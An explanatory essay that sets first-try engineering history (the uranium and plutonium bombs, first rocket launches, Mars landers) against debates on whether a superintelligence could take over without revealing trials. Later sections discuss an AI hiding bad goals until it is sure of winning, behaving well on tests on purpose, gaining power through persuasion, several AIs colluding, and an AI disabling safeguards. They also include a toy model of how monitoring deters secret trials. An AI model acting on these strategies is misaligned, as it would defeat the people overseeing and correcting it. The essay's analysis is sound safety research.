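People sometimes skip the full test, as the United States did with one of its first two types of atomic bomb. American scientists exploded a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test, before the United States dropped one like it on Nagasaki. But nobody had exploded a uranium bomb before the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

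The uranium bomb worked like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another to start a chain reaction. Scientists had tested the gun with ordinary uranium, which can't explode this way, and had measured in the laboratory how the explosive kind behaves, so they had good reason to expect the parts to work together. They had barely enough of the explosive kind for one bomb, and a full test would have used it up.

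The Manhattan Project had planned to use a gun design for its plutonium bomb, as it did for uranium. In 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from the new reactors gave off so many stray neutrons that the chain reaction in a gun would start too early and the bomb would fizzle. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned of this possibility in 1943, but nobody could tell how serious the problem was until a reactor had made some plutonium to measure.

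The alternative was to squeeze a ball of plutonium with explosives from every side at once. Small irregularities in the squeeze could ruin it, and nobody could calculate or measure the process well enough to be sure it would work. Two days before Trinity, a trial without plutonium seemed to show that the bomb would fail. The physicist Hans Bethe worked through the night and found that a perfect bomb would have given the same readings. The trial therefore hadn't shown that the bomb would fail, but the scientists still didn't know whether it would work. In their betting pool, the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, guessed that the explosion would equal 300 tons of TNT, but it equalled about 25,000.

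The decisive uncertainty was whether the explosives would squeeze the plutonium evenly, and tests of separate parts couldn't settle it. The gun design avoided that question but used about ten times as much material, so its designers were in effect using extra uranium to make up for what they didn't know.

### New rockets and space probes

Close to half of new rockets have failed on their first launch. SpaceX, Rocket Lab, Virgin Orbit, Astra Space, Firefly, ABL and Relativity all failed on their first attempt to reach orbit. Experience helps a great deal. SpaceX needed four launches to reach orbit with its small Falcon 1, but its much larger Falcon 9 succeeded on its first launch, in 2010. Blue Origin also reached orbit on its first attempt, in January 2025, after more than 20 years of work that included many shorter flights.

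These figures probably exaggerate how often a first attempt must fail, because a rocket company can choose to launch early with a cheap payload and learn from the result. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* similarly says that programmers release software that doesn't quite work and fix it later, because repairs are cheap. Because a space probe is expensive to replace, its designers spend far longer getting it right and give it general-purpose instruments, which let them try new ideas without launching another probe.

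Even that much care often isn't enough. The Soviet Union, Britain and the European Space Agency each failed with their first Mars lander, while the United States and China succeeded. Even the American lander, Viking 1, relied on feedback until late in the mission. Its controllers had planned to land on 4 July 1976, but pictures from orbit showed rough ground, so they spent another 16 days finding a better place.

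### Could an AI avoid revealing trials?

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that a superintelligence could carry out a decisive plan against humanity without first giving itself away. The essay is on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. His usual example is nanotechnology, machines that build things from individual atoms and molecules, and he expects a real superintelligence to find something at least as good. He also expects an AI with bad goals to hide them until it is nearly certain of winning.

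A week after the essay appeared, the blogger Sokolsky replied in *Contra EY* (2022) that nobody invents a major technology without trial and error, and that an AI would need people to carry out its trials. He estimates how long this would take from the history of earlier inventions. An American company designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War, drawing on decades of work on aircraft. For technologies with little earlier work to draw on, Sokolsky counts 27 years from the Wright brothers' first work to mass-produced aeroplanes, 63 from an early submarine to one that sank a warship, and 40 from relativity to the atomic bomb. He concludes that an AI would need at least 30 years to become independent of people, however clever it was.

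The historical figures don't support such a firm minimum. Factories built thousands of aeroplanes during the First World War, within 15 years of the Wrights' first flight. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the Trinity test came less than seven years later. One commenter also points out that inventors made little effort to improve submarines for much of those 63 years.

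Sokolsky's argument about factories is better. Even a highly automated factory makes a particular set of products, and it needs people to supply materials, change the equipment and finish the goods. An AI that wanted to outlive humanity would first have to replace the work of millions of people, which would be hard to do unnoticed. The argument doesn't apply to an AI that doesn't care about its own survival. Sokolsky answers that such an AI would either use dangers people could already unleash, making them only somewhat worse, or need new technology, which would require trials.

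titotal examined Yudkowsky's example itself in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). In the early 2000s, a group of researchers set out to build a factory that would assemble objects from single molecules, using diamond-like materials. They hoped to have it on sale by 2030. Most of them did theory, such as simulating a tool that would place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In one set of simulations, the better version of the tool failed four times out of five. A later paper claimed, from a more advanced simulation, that it worked every time.

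The only experimental team, at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. The surface was so hard to image that the team couldn't have told whether an atom was in the right place. titotal guesses that this kind of nanotechnology is at least 60 years away at the current pace, if it is possible at all. He expects AI to speed up parts of the research, but not to remove the need to prepare samples and find out why the last experiment failed. He thinks people would have a very good chance of noticing and stopping an AI that tried to develop the technology, if they were looking.

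The project's failure is good evidence that nanotechnology isn't an obvious lower bound, but weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do. The project was small and short of money, and titotal limits his forecast to about a decade and assumes no explosive rise in AI's abilities. One commenter objected that this assumption excludes the kind of AI Yudkowsky is worried about.

Commenters also argued about how much it matters if one example fails. Suppose there are ten independent ways for an AI to win, each with a 10% chance of being feasible. The chance that at least one is feasible is 65%, and ruling one out lowers it only to 61%. But if Yudkowsky chose nanotechnology because it was the clearest case, ruling it out should also reduce confidence in the other nine.

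### What secrecy costs

Secrecy and testing work against each other. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of working untested, each trial removes a tenth of the remaining chance of failure, and people notice each trial with probability d. If being noticed ends the plan, then after k trials

chance of success = (1 − d)^k × (1 − 0.9^(k+1))

| Chance that people notice each trial | Best number of trials | Chance of success |
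|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22 | 73% |
| 5% | 10 | 41% |
| 20% | 3 | 18% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why monitoring can help even if it misses most trials, since a planner that is being watched tests less and so acts on a worse plan.

Yudkowsky's supporters can answer that d might be very low. An AI could test parts separately, as rocket engineers do, and a single small test might reveal nothing about its purpose. The AI could simulate other trials. titotal replies that exact quantum calculations are far too hard for large systems, and that good approximations can take weeks on a supercomputer. But an AI could wait for weeks, and a commenter on *Contra EY* adds that it could avoid designs whose behaviour is hard to predict. Pathfinder's airbags relied on the same method, although it works only if some predictable design is good enough.

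Trials might also look harmless because people had asked for them. Sokolsky predicts that people would let AI run complex experiments and supply chains for decades, in the hope of better living standards, before it turned on them. The AI would then only need to hide what it meant to do with the results. Another of his commenters agrees that an AI would need a lot of trial and error, but expects the process to go much faster than human research if people cooperate. In that case, Sokolsky's 30 years would offer much less protection.

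An AI might gain power without new technology, through persuasion, money and the systems that people had already put it in charge of. Luuk's slow tests wouldn't hold back such a plan, because they delay only an agent that needs to learn something new about the physical world. The plan would also avoid the uncertainties of chemistry, but it would depend on how people respond. An AI can't predict that far ahead, though it can often adjust as it goes. This argument is probably the best reply to Sokolsky and titotal, because most of their evidence concerns inventions. It is also the hardest to test, since nobody has specified the plan.

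### The same argument against both sides

If complex plans rarely work the first time, an AI's attempt to take power would probably fail, but so would a first attempt to make a superintelligence safe. In the essay on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky says people must succeed on the "first critical try", when they first run an AI that could kill everyone if it had the wrong goals. They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but they couldn't learn from a failure on that try. He doesn't think the problem is impossible, and guesses that people would solve it within a hundred years with unlimited retries.

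*Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?* points out that software rarely works the first time it is tested, and cites this as a reason to doubt human efforts to make AI safe. *We will be around in 30 years* argues that the AI has the same problem, since it would have to hide its experiments and couldn't be sure that people hadn't given it false information. In *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, Ruthenis thinks that with enough careful thought, both humans and the AI could in principle succeed on the first try.

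Yudkowsky expects the AI's plan to work on the first attempt and humanity's to fail, while an optimist might expect the reverse. Either view can be internally consistent, because the two plans differ in several ways.

A superintelligence would by definition plan better than people. That helps when the answer follows from known facts, but Oppenheimer's team would still have had to test how evenly their explosives worked. People have the advantage in testing because they can do it openly. They can give an AI thousands of staged chances to misbehave, and the AI can't be certain which chance is real.

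Tests of an AI are less reliable than tests of a rocket, however, because AI models can already recognise some tests, which a rocket engine cannot do. Yudkowsky expects a capable AI to behave well on purpose until it no longer has to. He also thinks that experience will correct an AI's false beliefs but not its goals. An AI that misunderstands a machine will find out when the machine does something unexpected, but it may get no such signal that its goals are slightly wrong, as long as it behaves well in training. If he is right, an AI's skills will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour will.

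*The bullseye framework* gives a reason to expect the AI's own plan to fail. Developers fix the flaws that affect an AI's job and leave the others, so an AI would probably be bad at something it was never meant to do, such as conquering the planet. The essay acknowledges that companies may train AI in many of the skills involved, including strategic planning and getting people to do things.

A failed takeover might destroy the AI that attempted it, while people would survive and could learn from it. But another AI could try later. If 20 attempts each had an independent 5% chance of success, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded. In practice, the attempts wouldn't be independent, because people who had caught one AI would watch the next more closely.

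### Does there have to be a first critical try?

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that any act is a critical try if a wrong assumption would make it fatal. Drinking from a new bottle of water is one, since the water might be poisoned, but people don't worry because it almost certainly isn't. He adds that people sometimes succeed at difficult things the first time, as with the moon landing, by learning enough from less dangerous work. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, Apollo 10 took a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface.

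Carlsmith therefore thinks much depends on whether weaker AI systems resemble a superintelligence closely enough to learn from. If they do, making a superintelligence safe is like building the uranium bomb, where tests of the parts left little doubt that the whole would work. If the worst problems appear only in an AI that could win, it is like building the plutonium bomb without the Trinity test. Nobody knows which comparison is closer, but Yudkowsky's argument about hidden goals is a reason to fear that it is the second.

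Carlsmith also asks whether people have to reach the point where one failure is fatal. That point comes when AI could disempower humanity if it tried, which he calls having a decisive strategic advantage. A single AI might have that advantage, or several might have it only if they worked together. Many AIs could also disempower humanity by seeking power separately, either at around the same time or over a longer period.

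He thinks people should try to keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI, so that none ever has the advantage. But they may need other powerful AIs to do this, and those could join forces. Separate attempts spread over a long period would be easier to deal with, because people would have time to notice each one and respond.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that developers of early AI systems give top priority to safeguards that catch a badly behaved model and let people correct it, even after release. It compares a developer to a child bowling for the first time, who will almost certainly miss unless bumpers block the gutters. Like Webb's adjustable mirror, these safeguards let people make mistakes and try again, but only as long as the AI can't disable them, which it might try to do.
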